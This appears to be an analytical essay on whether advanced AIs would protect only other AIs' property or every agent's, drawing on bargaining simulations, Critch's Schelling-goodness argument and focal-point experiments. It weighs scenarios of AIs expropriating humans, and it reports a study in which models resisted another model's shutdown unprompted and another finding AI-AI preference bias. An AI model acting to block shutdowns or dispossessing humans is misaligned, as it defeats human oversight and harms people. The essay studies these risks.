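
Suppose a woman owns land worth $1 million that earns her 5% a year, and she needs $30,000 a year to live on. She has $20,000 a year to spare until a new 3% land tax takes $30,000. That leaves her $10,000 short, so she has to sell some land each year to make up the difference. If the price of land doesn't change, she'll have none left in about 55 years. AIs pay the tax at the same rate, but they have wages, and they may get the money back in public spending.

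A tax that rises slowly over decades would be a less alarming precedent than a seizure. Governments change tax rates all the time, and there would be no single day on which the AIs took the humans' property. A past act changes what everybody expects only if it stands out, and such a tax may not.

But a tax on idle wealth has the same drawback as a rule that protects only the useful. Obsolete AIs would have to pay it too, so AIs that expected to become obsolete would have reason to vote against it. A narrower tax, such as a very high tax on farmland, would avoid this problem. AIs don't eat, so it would hardly affect even obsolete ones. Its purpose would be easy to see, but AIs would have little reason to fear it.

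### How meaningless labels come to matter

These arguments rely heavily on thought experiments. Game theory offers some more systematic support for the claim that an AI-only rule can last, since in several models agents treat their own group well and outsiders badly for a very long time.

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated agents who meet in pairs to divide a pie. Each demands 30%, 50% or 70% of it. If the two demands add up to no more than 100%, both agents get what they demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. An agent's own payoff is therefore:

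| | Other demands 30% | Other demands 50% | Other demands 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 30%** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Demand 50%** | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Demand 70%** | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent remembers what its most recent opponents demanded and makes the demand that would do best against them. Asking for 30 is safe. Asking for 50 beats asking for 30 only if fewer than 40% of opponents ask for 70, and asking for 70 beats it only if more than about 43% ask for 30. So an agent whose opponents nearly always ask for 70 should ask for 30, which encourages them to keep asking for 70.

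Axtell and colleagues then labelled half of the agents dark and half light. The label did not affect an agent's ability, but the agents kept separate memories of dark and light opponents. Each simulation had 50 agents of each colour, which each remembered 20 encounters and chose their demands at random 20% of the time.

The outcome depended on where the agents started and on luck. In one run, nearly all the agents divided the pie equally after 150 rounds. In another, after 225 rounds, agents shared equally with their own colour, but when a dark agent met a light one, the dark agent got 70 and the light agent 30. In another run, the dark agents ended up dominating the light ones and sharing equally among themselves, while the light agents also fought each other over their shares.

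An AI-only rule requires equal treatment within a group to coexist with lasting mistreatment of outsiders. In Axtell and colleagues' model, equal division among all agents is the most stable outcome in the very long run, provided that memories are long and random demands are rare. But even without labels, groups of ten agents who remembered 13 encounters took over 100,000 rounds on average to get from constant quarrelling to equal division. The unequal arrangement between dark and light agents lasted even longer. With only ten agents of each colour and a memory of ten encounters, it broke down so rarely that the researchers didn't try to measure how long it lasted.

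The lights were better off than humans might be. They got 30%, and they could ruin any deal by demanding too much. More seriously, Axtell and colleagues assumed the point in dispute. An agent who meets a dark opponent uses only its memories of dark opponents, so nothing that happens to the lights can make it more wary of the darks. If AIs kept their expectations separate in this way, they could mistreat humans for a very long time without coming to distrust each other, but the simulations can't show whether AIs would keep them separate.

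In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor explains why people might start using a meaningless label as a social category. Some coordination problems require people to do different things, as when one dancer has to lead and the other has to follow. If two strangers each choose at random, they'll succeed half the time. If the population is split into two equal groups, and members of the first group lead whenever they meet members of the second, meetings between the groups always succeed. These are half of all meetings, so the overall success rate rises from 50% to 75%. Both groups therefore benefit from paying attention to the label. Once they do, they can also use it to decide who gets the larger share of a resource.

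O'Connor's later survey, *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (2022), compares models with and without such groups. Fair division tends to emerge in the models without them because it's an efficient way to share resources, but discriminatory norms often emerge when the groups are present.

Group size also matters. In *The Cultural Red King Effect* (2017), O'Connor found that minorities tend to get less simply because they deal with the majority more often than the majority deals with them. If 10% of a population belongs to the minority and people meet at random, minority members meet the majority in 90% of their encounters, while majority members meet the minority in only 10% of theirs. The minority therefore adapts faster. When asking for little is the safest early response, the minority settles on it, and the majority then learns to ask for more.

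Humans could be a tiny minority in an economy with trillions of AI copies, but the last few copies of an obsolete model would be a minority too. If a group's size can affect its share of resources, those copies may get a poor deal from other AIs even if those AIs never break the AI-only rule.

### Helping one's own kind

*The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), by Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod, models agents that can help their neighbours on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Each agent has one of four colours and two rules, one for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and one for neighbours of other colours. Helping cuts the helper's chance of reproducing by one percentage point and raises the recipient's by three. Offspring appear in empty cells next to their parents and nearly always inherit their colour and rules.

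After 2,000 rounds, about three-quarters of the agents helped only their own colour, compared with the quarter expected if neither rule had affected reproduction. The strategy spread because offspring stayed close to their parents, so a neighbour of the same colour was often a relative who would also help. The agents didn't need to remember anything or expect anything in return.

It's less clear that favouring one's own colour makes a population more cooperative. In *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (2015), Andrew Bausch removed the groups from the model and found that cooperation increased. He also showed that the original findings were sensitive to the model's assumptions about geography. Those assumptions fit AIs poorly, since a new copy of an AI can run on any suitable computer, however far it is from the original.

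An earlier model, in Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod's *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (2001), had a less peaceful outcome. Each of its 100 agents had a tag (a number between 0 and 1) and a tolerance. An agent helped another only if their tags differed by no more than the helper's tolerance. Helping lowered the helper's score by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Each agent had three chances to help per generation. Agents with higher scores had more offspring, whose tags and tolerances sometimes changed at random.

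Average tolerance started at about 0.5, but in a typical run it had fallen to 0.02 by generation 70, because intolerant agents received help from many others and gave it to few. Agents with very similar tags then grew to 75 to 80% of the population and helped one another. Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations each, agents helped in 73.6% of the cases where they had the chance.

No cluster stayed dominant, however. Suppose its members have tags of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.027, and a mutant appears with a tag of 0.52 and a tolerance of 0.005. The members help the mutant, which doesn't help them back. A member that gives help three times and receives it three times scores 2.7, while the mutant scores 3. The mutant has more offspring, which help each other but not the old members, and the old cluster dies out. Helping becomes much rarer and then recovers, until another mutant starts the process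 again. In the run that Riolo and colleagues describe, a new cluster took over at generation 226 and again at generation 356.

This looks like the risk C faces. The practice of helping one's own kind survives, but the agents who relied on it don't, because newcomers define their own kind in a way that excludes those agents.

Yet the model doesn't show that excluding outsiders leads to further exclusions. The agents remember nothing, so they can't learn from an exclusion. Clusters become vulnerable as they grow more tolerant. Average tolerance was 0.010 when a cluster took over and 0.027 by the time its dominance ended. *A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation* (Traulsen and Schuster, 2003) solves a simpler version of the model and traces the swings to random changes that make intolerant agents tolerant more often than the reverse. The agents also have no way to punish a newcomer that takes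 help without giving any, as AIs might.

An important feature of Hammond and Axelrod's model is that its labels are four fixed colours, so nobody can draw a finer line within a colour. Tags on a continuous scale always allow a finer line. AIs could use either kind of label. The line between software and flesh is fairly sharp, but AIs also differ in developer, model family, version and ability, and any of these could serve as a narrower boundary.

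### Do current models favour AIs?

Some evidence suggests that language models already prefer the work of other language models. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five models to choose between a description written by a person and one written by a language model for each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The models saw each pair in both orders, because some tend to pick whichever text comes first. For the products, GPT-4 reduced each human-written description to a list of facts, and the models wrote new descriptions from those facts. None of the texts had an author label.

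Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item, made the same choices for texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the AI-written text.

| AI-written text | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: products | 89% | 36% |
| GPT-4: papers | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-4: films | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5: products | 66% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5: papers | 60% | 49% |
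| GPT-3.5: films | 56% | 57% |

The difference was largest for products and vanished for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because there were so few human judges. All five models also date from 2024 or earlier.

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that because the texts weren't labelled, the preference may have little to do with recognising AI authorship. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, pointed out that experts typically write product descriptions and abstracts, so the human texts weren't careless work. This makes it less likely that the models were just picking the better text, but it doesn't show that they chose it because an AI wrote it. A person who used GPT-4 to write an advertisement would presumably get the same advantage as an AI seller. Laurito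 and colleagues worry that the preference will penalise people who can't or won't pay for AI writing help.

Some models' texts were more popular than others', but models don't seem to favour their own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the choices and found that, for products, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three types of item, the estimated advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which is small enough to be due to chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an advantage of five points. These data give no sign that models would split into rival families if they came to favour AIs as a group.

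But a shared preference isn't a convention. Each model chose alone and gained nothing by matching the others, so it had no reason to consider what they would choose. In a convention, models would favour AI-written texts because they expected other models to do the same. Researchers could test for this by, for example, telling a model that the others prefer human-written texts and seeing whether it switches.

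In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), the computer scientist Dawn Song and her colleagues reported that leading models sometimes act to prevent another model's shutdown without being told to. This is closer to a protection norm, but again there's no evidence that the models do it because they expect other AIs to follow the same rule. Kahn reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that Song's team doesn't know what causes the behaviour and hasn't tested whether models would do as much to save a human employee's job. One possible cause is that safety training gave the models too broad an idea of harm. They would then be extending to AIs a concern they had learned to show for humans, which is nearer to the all-agents rule than to an AI-only one.

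## The case that protecting every agent is the natural point of agreement

AIs that had never dealt with one another would have no past behaviour to go on, so each would have to work out separately which rule the others expected. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who does AI research at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that even total strangers could agree on some moral questions in this way, including whether it's bad to kill and steal. He argued this in February 2026 in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, the essay with the example of two people trying to meet in Paris. If he's right, the all-agents rule may have an advantage over the AI-only rule, because any intelligent being could arrive at it from scratch.

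### A matching game for the whole cosmos

Critch starts with a question that has a fixed set of answers, such as "Is stealing good or bad?", and a population of beings who answer it with little or no communication. Each tries to give the answer that will be most common, and this is common knowledge. He calls the most common answer the population's Schelling answer. In the cosmic version of the game, the population includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation, and they share no history. If their most common answer would be "bad", then stealing is "Schelling-bad".

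This is a prediction about how a huge and varied population would play a game, and Critch insists that it's different from claiming that stealing *is* bad. "Bad" here means only that stealing counts against a plan, though other considerations may outweigh it.

Trying to match can turn a slight leaning into near-unanimity. Suppose 60% of a population would answer "bad" if they were only giving their own opinion. Two members picked at random would agree 52% of the time. But if everyone knows about the 60% and wants to match, everyone should answer "bad", and they will always agree. Critch adds that larger groups make this easier. Someone who doubts that a friend will turn up at the Eiffel Tower may not bother to walk there, but if ten strangers are also trying to meet, the most popular place becomes easier to predict. More people then think the walk is worthwhile, which makes it more worthwhile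 for the rest.

But the answer depends on who is playing. A commenter who had lived in Paris for most of their life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. When the commenter asked Google's Gemini model, it chose the Eiffel Tower in English and the square in French. Critch replied that it is important to compare the answers of different populations, and that balancing them is much of the hard work of moral reasoning. In the opening example, A, B, C and D mainly need to match one another and have little reason to care what the rest of the cosmos would say. If most of them lean towards "AIs only" and know it, the wish to match will strengthen that leaning just as effectively.

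### The argument about stealing

Critch defines stealing as crossing the boundaries around an agent's resources without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. The victim must be capable of coordinating with others. Humans are capable of this, so taking a power station from its human owners counts as stealing. The definition excludes predation and parasitism where these are stable enough for everyone to expect them.

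His argument has five steps:

1. It's easy to make a case for a norm against stealing. Anything that has plans and resources needs some of them to stay where it put them. Even the chemical processes in a bacterium mustn't interfere with each other too much, and computer programs have to respect each other's memory.
2. It's hard to make a case for "stealing is good". Everyone would have to spend heavily on guarding what they had. The exceptions are societies whose members have no plans of their own, or ones that mean something else by "stealing".
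3. This difference is easy to notice. The case against stealing is short and general enough for very different minds to find it independently.
4. Those who are trying to match will expect the others to notice it too, so they will answer "bad".
5. "Bad" is therefore the most common answer.

Critch also argues that the norm works at every scale. Two neighbours who don't rob each other can both plan ahead, and so can two cities or two civilisations. Such norms help civilisations grow, and larger civilisations make up more of the population that is answering.

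Step 3 is less secure than it looks. Critch gives an example in which 10% of a population answers "good" for a simple reason, 20% answers "bad" for a simple reason, and 70% answers "good" for a reason that is very hard to understand. Someone who couldn't follow the hard reasoning might wrongly guess that "bad" was the most common answer. Critch hasn't ruled out that larger civilisations have a similarly hard argument about stealing. Humans could make the same mistake when predicting what far more capable AIs will find obvious.

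*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* raises a broader doubt, because it does not assume that societies converge on any kind of question, even a factual one. It points out that societies punish people for breaking silly rules as well as important ones, which makes it hard to tell which rules cooperation needs. This is a reason not to infer universal rules from the customs of any one society. It is a weaker objection to Critch's first two steps, which rely on what any society needs to function.

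### Civilisations that rob only outsiders

An AI-only rule would be more like the rule of raiders who forbid theft at home but rob their neighbours than a rule that stealing is good. Critch argues that such raiders already accept that stealing is bad among those they coordinate with, and have drawn the boundary narrowly. He adds that they can follow his argument and see that larger groups need the same rule. If they had to give the same answer as the rest of the cosmos, they would answer "bad" even if they went on raiding.

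The first answer describes the raiders fairly but gives them no reason to move the boundary. They gain from moving it if their neighbours can hurt them or have something to trade. This is true of two civilisations of similar strength, but it may not be true of AIs and humans.

A dominant AI may also have no larger group to join, since nobody on Earth would be more powerful. One commenter observed that norms are more likely to spread upwards if civilisations have yet to discover larger scales of coordination and power is widely distributed, and less likely if one company takes over the world.

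Boundaries have widened in the past, though perhaps not for Critch's reason. In *How does The Circle grow, exactly?*, Ray Arnold recalls telling a simplified story about a man who realises that trade is worth more than stolen cattle and tries to persuade his group to stop robbing outsiders. A commenter called lsuser objected that empires had grown rich from trade while still robbing their trading partners, and stopped robbing conquered peoples only after absorbing them. In lsuser's example, Paris made people in the French countryside speak Parisian French before accepting them as its own. Arnold ended up largely agreeing. Humans would have poor prospects of being absorbed by AIs in this way, because becoming an AI is harder than learning a language.

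At the end of his essay, Critch asks whether it is good or bad to exclude a class of intelligent systems, such as "humans" or "AIs", *irrevocably* from the agents with whom one might coordinate. This is close to the choice between the two rules. He answers "bad" but leaves out the detailed argument, partly because he would find it reassuring if humans and AIs could work out the answer for themselves. He also thinks it's good to be cautious for now about whom to accept as a partner, since this rewards those who show they can be trusted. An AI could agree with Critch on both points and still exclude humans until they passed a test it had designed.

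### Two questions instead of one

The most damaging objection in the comments comes from someone who accepts nearly all of the argument. This commenter agreed that the raiders would answer "bad" if asked about stealing, but expected them to find the question unnatural because it lumps together stealing from insiders and stealing from outsiders. The commenter thought that if the raiders could answer separately, they would agree much more readily that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good.

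Critch strongly agreed that it's important to split questions up in different ways. He still thought the cosmic answer about stealing from outsiders would be "bad", because groups are themselves members of something larger, so stealing between them is still stealing, at a larger scale. But he suspected the answer might be "outsiders" if the question was whether it's *better* to steal from outsiders or insiders, perhaps because people deal with outsiders less often. He wasn't confident, since he didn't know how often such thefts would start wars. The commenter granted that the argument about scale was plausible, but noted that law is harder to enforce between nations than between neighbours, which makes it harder for nations to stop robbing each other.

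The matching game can't settle this dispute, because everyone in it receives the same question, while A, B and C would each have to choose their own. If each asks whether one may take things from any agent that can make agreements, Critch's argument leads to the all-agents rule. If each asks whether AIs may take things from AIs, it leads to the AI-only rule, and humans never come up. So the AIs have to match on the question before the answer can help them, and the five steps don't establish which question they would pick.

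The commenter Wei Dai made a related objection. Dai often stops coding agents that are going wrong and reclaims their resources, and those agents do the same to their subagents. A civilisation might run like this, with countless agents that all share the goals of one central superintelligence. Such a civilisation might consider asking permission a waste of resources, or might never think about theft at all. Dai concluded that the norm against stealing depends on a civilisation's members having different goals, and on thieves being unable to create loyal agents who can make full use of what they steal.

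Critch asked how often Dai interrupted these agents. If Dai did so after more than half of the tokens (the small units of text a model produces), Critch thought it would be strange to treat them as separate agents. Dai replied that this missed the main point, which was that other civilisations might not be trying to agree on human questions. Critch answered that he doesn't assume they are. The shared wish to agree is part of the thought experiment, and real agents may or may not have it.

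Dai's civilisation matters most if a single AI takes over, and Assadi also concedes that property rights would do little for humans in that case. Step 1 still applies to A, B and C as long as they have different goals.

### Grass, coding agents and humans

Another commenter doubted that norms anywhere stop very powerful beings from flattening much weaker ones. The commenter thought such norms make obvious sense between beings whose power differs by no more than a few orders of magnitude, and perhaps only if they can communicate or adapt their behaviour to each other. Critch's argument might extend to beings that are somewhat less capable of acting for themselves, but the commenter needed a better reason to apply it to grass. Taking resources from Dai's coding agents isn't really stealing under Critch's definition, because AI agents don't currently have any resource rights to violate.

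Critch called this last point important. He agreed that boundaries protect grass less than they protect humans, but warned against rounding a small value down to zero. He preferred saying that grass has "almost no moral value" to saying it has none. The commenter found this fairly compelling. Someone else replied that if grass has any value, enough of it would outweigh a human, and Critch asked why each extra patch couldn't count for less than the one before.

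In most respects humans would fall on the protected side. They can talk, make agreements and respond to threats, and they own property that everybody recognises. They might fall on the unprotected side if AIs became thousands or millions of times more powerful.

Their property is also less secure under the definition than it seems. A civilisation of AIs could cancel human ownership and then treat humans as people now treat coding agents. The cancellation would upset everybody's expectations, so it would count as stealing. But if AIs then took whatever humans managed to acquire, year after year, everyone would come to expect it, and it might count as stable predation instead.

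Giving human losses a weight slightly above zero wouldn't help much either. If AIs gave a human's loss a thousandth of the weight they gave their own gain, they would take a farm worth $1 million to its owner whenever they stood to gain more than $1,000.

One commenter proposed that it's Schelling-*good* to exploit beings who have no power. Critch disagreed, except where nobody powerful was willing to defend them. He expects beings that can feel to want a kind of insurance in case they become powerless themselves, which resembles the argument that AIs will protect the obsolete because they'll be obsolete themselves one day. He is less sure of this than of the answer about stealing. The commenter replied that plenty of beings on Earth have no powerful defenders.

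### Knowing a rule and following it

Critch distinguishes recognising a norm (seeing that it's the answer others would give) from endorsing it (telling others that it's good) and from adhering to it. A robber, for example, can know that robbery is wrong and still rob people. Critch grew up around communities where everyone knew that the expected answer about premarital sex was "bad", but most people had it anyway. By his account, a norm could be the Schelling answer even if only 1% of the cosmos followed it to any degree.

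So A might see that every civilisation would call the robbery of humans bad, say so in public, and rob them anyway. Critch accepts this, and says his argument won't automatically control humans or AIs. One reader asked why anyone would want to act on such answers. Critch replied that they deserve some weight, and that AIs and humans are less likely to end up in a mutually destructive conflict if both give them some attention.

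He also offers selfish reasons to follow simple, widely acceptable norms. An agent that does so will find more partners and spend less on hostile relationships. These benefits depend on how the other agents respond. If B and C will trade with A no matter how it treats humans, A doesn't lose any partners by robbing humans.

Critch speculates that Earth might be an artificial world observed by somebody more powerful, or that its civilisation might eventually meet powerful aliens who judge it by how it treated the weak. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) likewise suggests that there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", and that it may be prudent to build superintelligent AI that respects them. But he warns that focusing exclusively on the welfare of humans and other earthly beings may be unwise, so these norms wouldn't necessarily favour humans.

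Even a small chance of being watched could deter A from robbing humans. Suppose A would gain 50 from the robbery but could lose everything it has, worth 10,000, if powerful observers disapproved. A 1% chance of such observers would mean an average loss of 100, which is more than the gain. But an equal chance of observers who would reward ruthlessness by the same amount would cancel this out. The commenter who raised the case of powerless beings expects the first powerful aliens that humans meet to be pragmatic expansionists.

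Recognition could still help humans if B and C were willing to punish A but neither dared to act alone. If both recognised the same rule, each could predict which of A's acts the other was likely to resist. Knowing that the other disapproved of robbery wouldn't be enough, though, because each would also need to believe that the other would join in.

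## Which boundary stands out, and whether that matters when payoffs differ

The AIs would have to agree on whom the rule protects, and they could draw the boundary in at least five places:

| Boundary | Kind or degree | What could blur it |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent able to make agreements | Mostly kind | Small children, very simple AIs |
| All AIs | Kind, for now | Uploaded people, brain implants, companies with human and AI owners |
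| AIs above some level of skill | Degree | Any upgrade |
| One family of models | Kind, if ancestry is clear | Models trained on another family's output |
| A single AI | Kind | Copies and later versions |

Schelling's standard for limits in war favours differences of kind. A level of skill is the worst of the five boundaries by that standard, because it draws a line within a range of small differences. The other four look better, but each could fail in some cases.

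### Where each boundary could give way

The boundary around all AIs is sharp today but might not stay sharp. An *upload*, a computer emulation of a person's brain like Hanson's ems, would run on the same chips as A and might do the same work. It would be an AI if judged by its hardware but a human if judged by its origin. Either test gives a clear answer, but somebody has to choose the test, and C would then watch A decide whom the rule covers. A human who does half their thinking with an implant would raise the same problem.

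Companies could blur the boundary much sooner. If humans own 60% of a company and AIs own 40%, A robs both when it seizes the company's factory. A could compensate the AI shareholders, but some of them might be funds in which humans also hold shares. Assadi expects mixed organisations to develop because AIs and humans are good at different things. He thinks AIs are more likely to rob humans if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs suddenly meets human society. That could happen if AIs improved their own software very quickly, to which he gave a 5 to 10% chance in January 2026.

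If the rule protects AIs that score above 80 on some test, A has no special reason to stop at 80 rather than 81. Human law contains thresholds like this. Many countries let people vote at 18, though people change little on their eighteenth birthday, and nobody expects the voting age to rise year by year. But a legislature sets the voting age and courts enforce it. People who reach 18 also never fall below the voting age again, whereas AIs can fall below a standard that newer AIs keep raising.

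The AIs would also have to decide which skills to test. As Assadi points out, the models of early 2026 could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight, so they had no single place on a scale of human ability. AIs are easier to compare with one another, since a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at others. A test of what AIs do well might exclude nearly all humans at first, and A could later use it to exclude the weaker AIs.

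Ancestry gives a clearer boundary, but developers often train one model on another's output, so families can mix. Members of a family may also be unusually good at acting together. In Aharon and colleagues' experiments on focal points, language models from the same family matched one another's choices much more often than models from different families did, because their answers varied less. If that remains true of more capable AIs, A's relatives could agree on "our family only" more easily than all AIs could agree on "AIs only".

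A boundary around a single AI requires no agreement with anyone else, but the AI would still have to decide whether its copies and later versions counted as itself, particularly once they had different memories and jobs.

That leaves the all-agents rule. *The Animals Issue*, by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, defines a rational agent as one that can govern its behaviour by universal rules and think about the benefits and drawbacks of everyone following them. Nearly all human adults can do this, and so could uploads, people with implants and the members of mixed organisations, so the AIs would not have to decide hard cases about them. The hard cases are those with the least of this ability, such as a toddler, or an AI that can discuss a contract but has forgotten it by the next conversation. A could also make agreements harder to enter. If every party had to check a mathematical proof about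 the other parties' software, only those skilled enough to do so could make agreements.

### Carruthers on lines within humanity

Carruthers dealt with a similar choice in an earlier book with the same title, *The Animals Issue* (1992). As a contractualist, he takes morality to be the rules that rational agents would agree on. He assumes that animals aren't rational agents, so on his view they have no rights of their own. But babies and people with severe dementia aren't rational agents either, and hardly anyone would accept a theory that denied them rights.

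In the chapter *Contractualism and Animals*, he tries to solve this problem with a slippery slope argument:

1. There's no sharp boundary between a baby and an adult, between a person of low intelligence and one with a severe mental disability, or between an ordinary old person and a senile one.
2. If only rational agents had rights, unscrupulous people could exploit the uncertainty about who qualifies, and they would end up mistreating rational agents too.
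3. There is a sharp boundary between humans and all other animals, so excluding animals doesn't create this danger.
4. Rational agents should therefore choose rules that give rights to every human and to no animals.

Carruthers bases the boundary on which arguments people would fall for, not on intelligence, since he accepts that a chimpanzee may be more intelligent than some humans. Even people who wanted a genocide would not take seriously someone who reasoned from excluding animals to excluding babies, and from there to genocide.

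Before turning to the slippery slope argument, Carruthers considers and rejects an argument much like the one about robbing the old, that people would protect the senile because they may become senile themselves. He replies that some people would rather die than live in that state, and that somebody who has lost all their memories, beliefs and character may no longer be the same person. Neither reply weakens Assadi and Barnett's argument much. An obsolete AI would have the same mind as before and would still want its savings, because only the AIs around it would have changed. But an AI that kept up by upgrading itself heavily might well wonder whether the later version would still be itself.

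### Objections to the slope

Several philosophers have objected that Carruthers doesn't justify treating humans and animals differently when their mental abilities are the same. Alastair Norcross argues that social contract theory fails to justify this difference, and that its well-known versions beg the question against animals. *Carruthers and the Argument from Marginal Cases* (2001) makes the same objection and proposes a two-tier moral theory to repair his account. If they're right, the line around humanity is unfair, but it might still be stable, which is what matters for C.

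Carruthers considers the objection that people who understand the theory can see through attempts to abuse it. If children gain rights as they become more rational, nobody can use a baby's lack of rights to argue that an adult has none. Carruthers answers that most people aren't very interested in theory and need rules they can easily understand. He thinks that once people talk of some humans as having no rights, others will try to draw further distinctions.

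The other objection is that many societies practised infanticide and still treated everyone else with respect. Carruthers replies that most of these societies were close to starvation, and that failing to keep an infant alive may be ungenerous without violating its rights. He adds that custom and religion upheld these practices, whereas modern rules have to survive open debate. With this last reply, he concedes that a line within humanity can last if nobody questions it. Developers might be able to produce the same effect by training AIs to take some boundary for granted.

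Carruthers's treatment of abortion weakens the argument further. He admits that no clear line separates a foetus from a baby, yet he thinks people could keep a rule allowing early abortion from being abused, because they don't naturally respond to an early foetus as they do to a baby. So a gradual difference doesn't always lead to a slippery slope. He calls the danger of abuse an empirical assumption, and he supports it with general remarks about human psychology rather than cases in which a line moved.

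### The same argument among AIs

A defender of the AI-only rule could adapt Carruthers's argument by putting AIs in the place of humans and humans in the place of animals. The argument would be that AIs differ from one another by small steps, so any line among them would be open to abuse, while the line between AIs and humans is sharp. Every AI worried about its own safety should therefore want to protect all AIs, but could leave humans out. If somebody argued that A's seizure of a farm entitled it to seize C's data centre, the other AIs would find this no more convincing than humans would find the argument that eating beef justifies eating people.

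But the animals Carruthers discusses aren't rational agents, as every contracting party is. He says in the later essay that if Mars turned out to have rational agents, they would have full moral standing. Humans would be in the Martians' position among AIs. If A robs humans even though they can make and keep agreements, C can no longer cite its own ability to make agreements as a reason why A won't rob C. It can cite only the fact that it is an AI, which may be enough.

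The gap between humans and AIs could also narrow if intermediate cases appeared, such as uploads and people with implants. The line between humans and animals is sharp partly because Neanderthals and other intermediate species died out.

AIs might also be much better at theory than Carruthers's ordinary people. If so, they could stick to a complicated boundary, and excluding humans would be less dangerous to C. But they could also stick to a boundary that depended on skill, which might exclude C.

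In the later essay, Carruthers mainly argues instead that people love their children and aged parents so much that they would fight any society that denied those relatives rights. If AIs cared about humans this deeply, a rule protecting only AIs would be unstable too. It wouldn't be enough for AIs to care about humans as people care about pets. Carruthers thinks that attachment to pets is weaker and may depend on local culture. He would give pets only the protection that property gets, so an owner shouldn't take up arms if the public interest required their dog's death.

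### Matching for money

Even a sharp boundary may not attract AIs that would do better with a different one. Economists have studied this problem by having people play games like Schelling's and varying the prizes.

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) studied matching games experimentally, and researchers have since repeated and extended Schelling's results many times. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) concludes from this work that people find focal points easily when every successful match pays everybody the same.

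Unequal prizes make it much harder. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had pairs of people play a matching game with two options, labelled X and Y. In the basic version both players got $5 for a match. In the other versions, one player got $5 and the other got more, and which of them got more depended on whether they matched on X or on Y. Isoni and colleagues give these figures:

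| Larger prize | Players choosing X | Pairs expected to match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 (equal prizes) | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 | 48% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to make players coordinate less than 50% of the time, the rate they would have achieved by tossing coins. When the larger payoff was $5.10, the players who would earn more from X chose it less often than the others did. When it was $6 or $10, most players chose whatever paid them more. Crawford and colleagues suggest that people think only a few steps ahead. A player who expects the other to be greedy may give way, and if both give way they fail to coordinate, just as they do when both are greedy.

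Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran versions of the game with prizes a tenth as large and three times as large. Larger prizes made people more likely to match on the salient label when the players' prizes were equal, but made no difference when they were unequal. The AIs' stakes would be enormous, but that is no reason to expect them to match more reliably if they want different boundaries.

### When a cue still works

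Salience helped players coordinate more when the game looked like bargaining. Isoni and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which two players sat at opposite sides of a board of 81 squares with two valuable discs on it. Each player secretly claimed one or both discs and kept whatever they had claimed, unless both players claimed the same disc, in which case both got nothing. In some games each disc was close to one player's base, which suggested an obvious division. In others the positions didn't favour any division. The table shows the share of the available money the players would win on average.

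| Value of the two discs | Each disc close to one player | No such cue |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

When the discs were worth 6 and 5, more than three-quarters of players claimed the closer one, even though some could have claimed a more valuable disc. Closeness still helped when the discs were worth 8 and 3, but it no longer made a significant difference when they were worth 10 and 1. So a boundary that stands out may keep some of its influence when C would prefer a different one, as long as C wouldn't gain much from the change.

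Schelling's players accepted unequal prizes, and so did these players when the inequality was small. But it isn't clear from these games whether people object to getting less or to giving up the option they prefer. *The Pizza Night Game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separates the two. Its example is a couple choosing between two pizza restaurants when only the wife particularly likes pizza. She will enjoy the evening more wherever they go, but neither of them has any reason to prefer one restaurant. People agreed more often in games like this, even when one player got 17 and the other got 4, than in games where each player preferred a different option. So C might readily accept a boundary under which A is far richer, as long as A would be just as rich under any other boundary. Agreement is harder when A does best under one boundary and C under another.

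People also respond to cues about who deserves what. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, two players shared £10 if they could put four aces together and their demands added up to no more than £10. The cards were dealt at random, and neither player could win without the other's aces. Among players with two aces, 95% demanded £5. Among those with one ace, only 48% demanded £5, and another 33% demanded £2.50. Among those with three aces, 52% demanded £5 and only 12% demanded £7.50. The equal split was still the most popular choice, but a meaningless difference in contribution led many people to demand a different amount. This cue might work against humans who owned part of an economy of AIs but contributed nothing to it.

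### The strongest party as a focal point

These experiments attached cues to the options, but cues attached to the players may be more effective when interests conflict. Isoni and colleagues discuss a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and others in which two players who chose matching options got 600 points for one and 200 for the other, and the option determined who got more. With nothing to tell the players apart, they reached the first player's favourite outcome in only 19% of games. Cooper and colleagues then let the first player quit before the game began and take 100 points instead. Quitting made no sense, since even the worse match was worth 200, but the players now reached the first player's favourite outcome 63% of the time. Letting the first player move first had almost the same effect (62%), even though the second player couldn't see the move. When the first player could send a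 non-binding message about what he or she would do, the figure rose to 96%.

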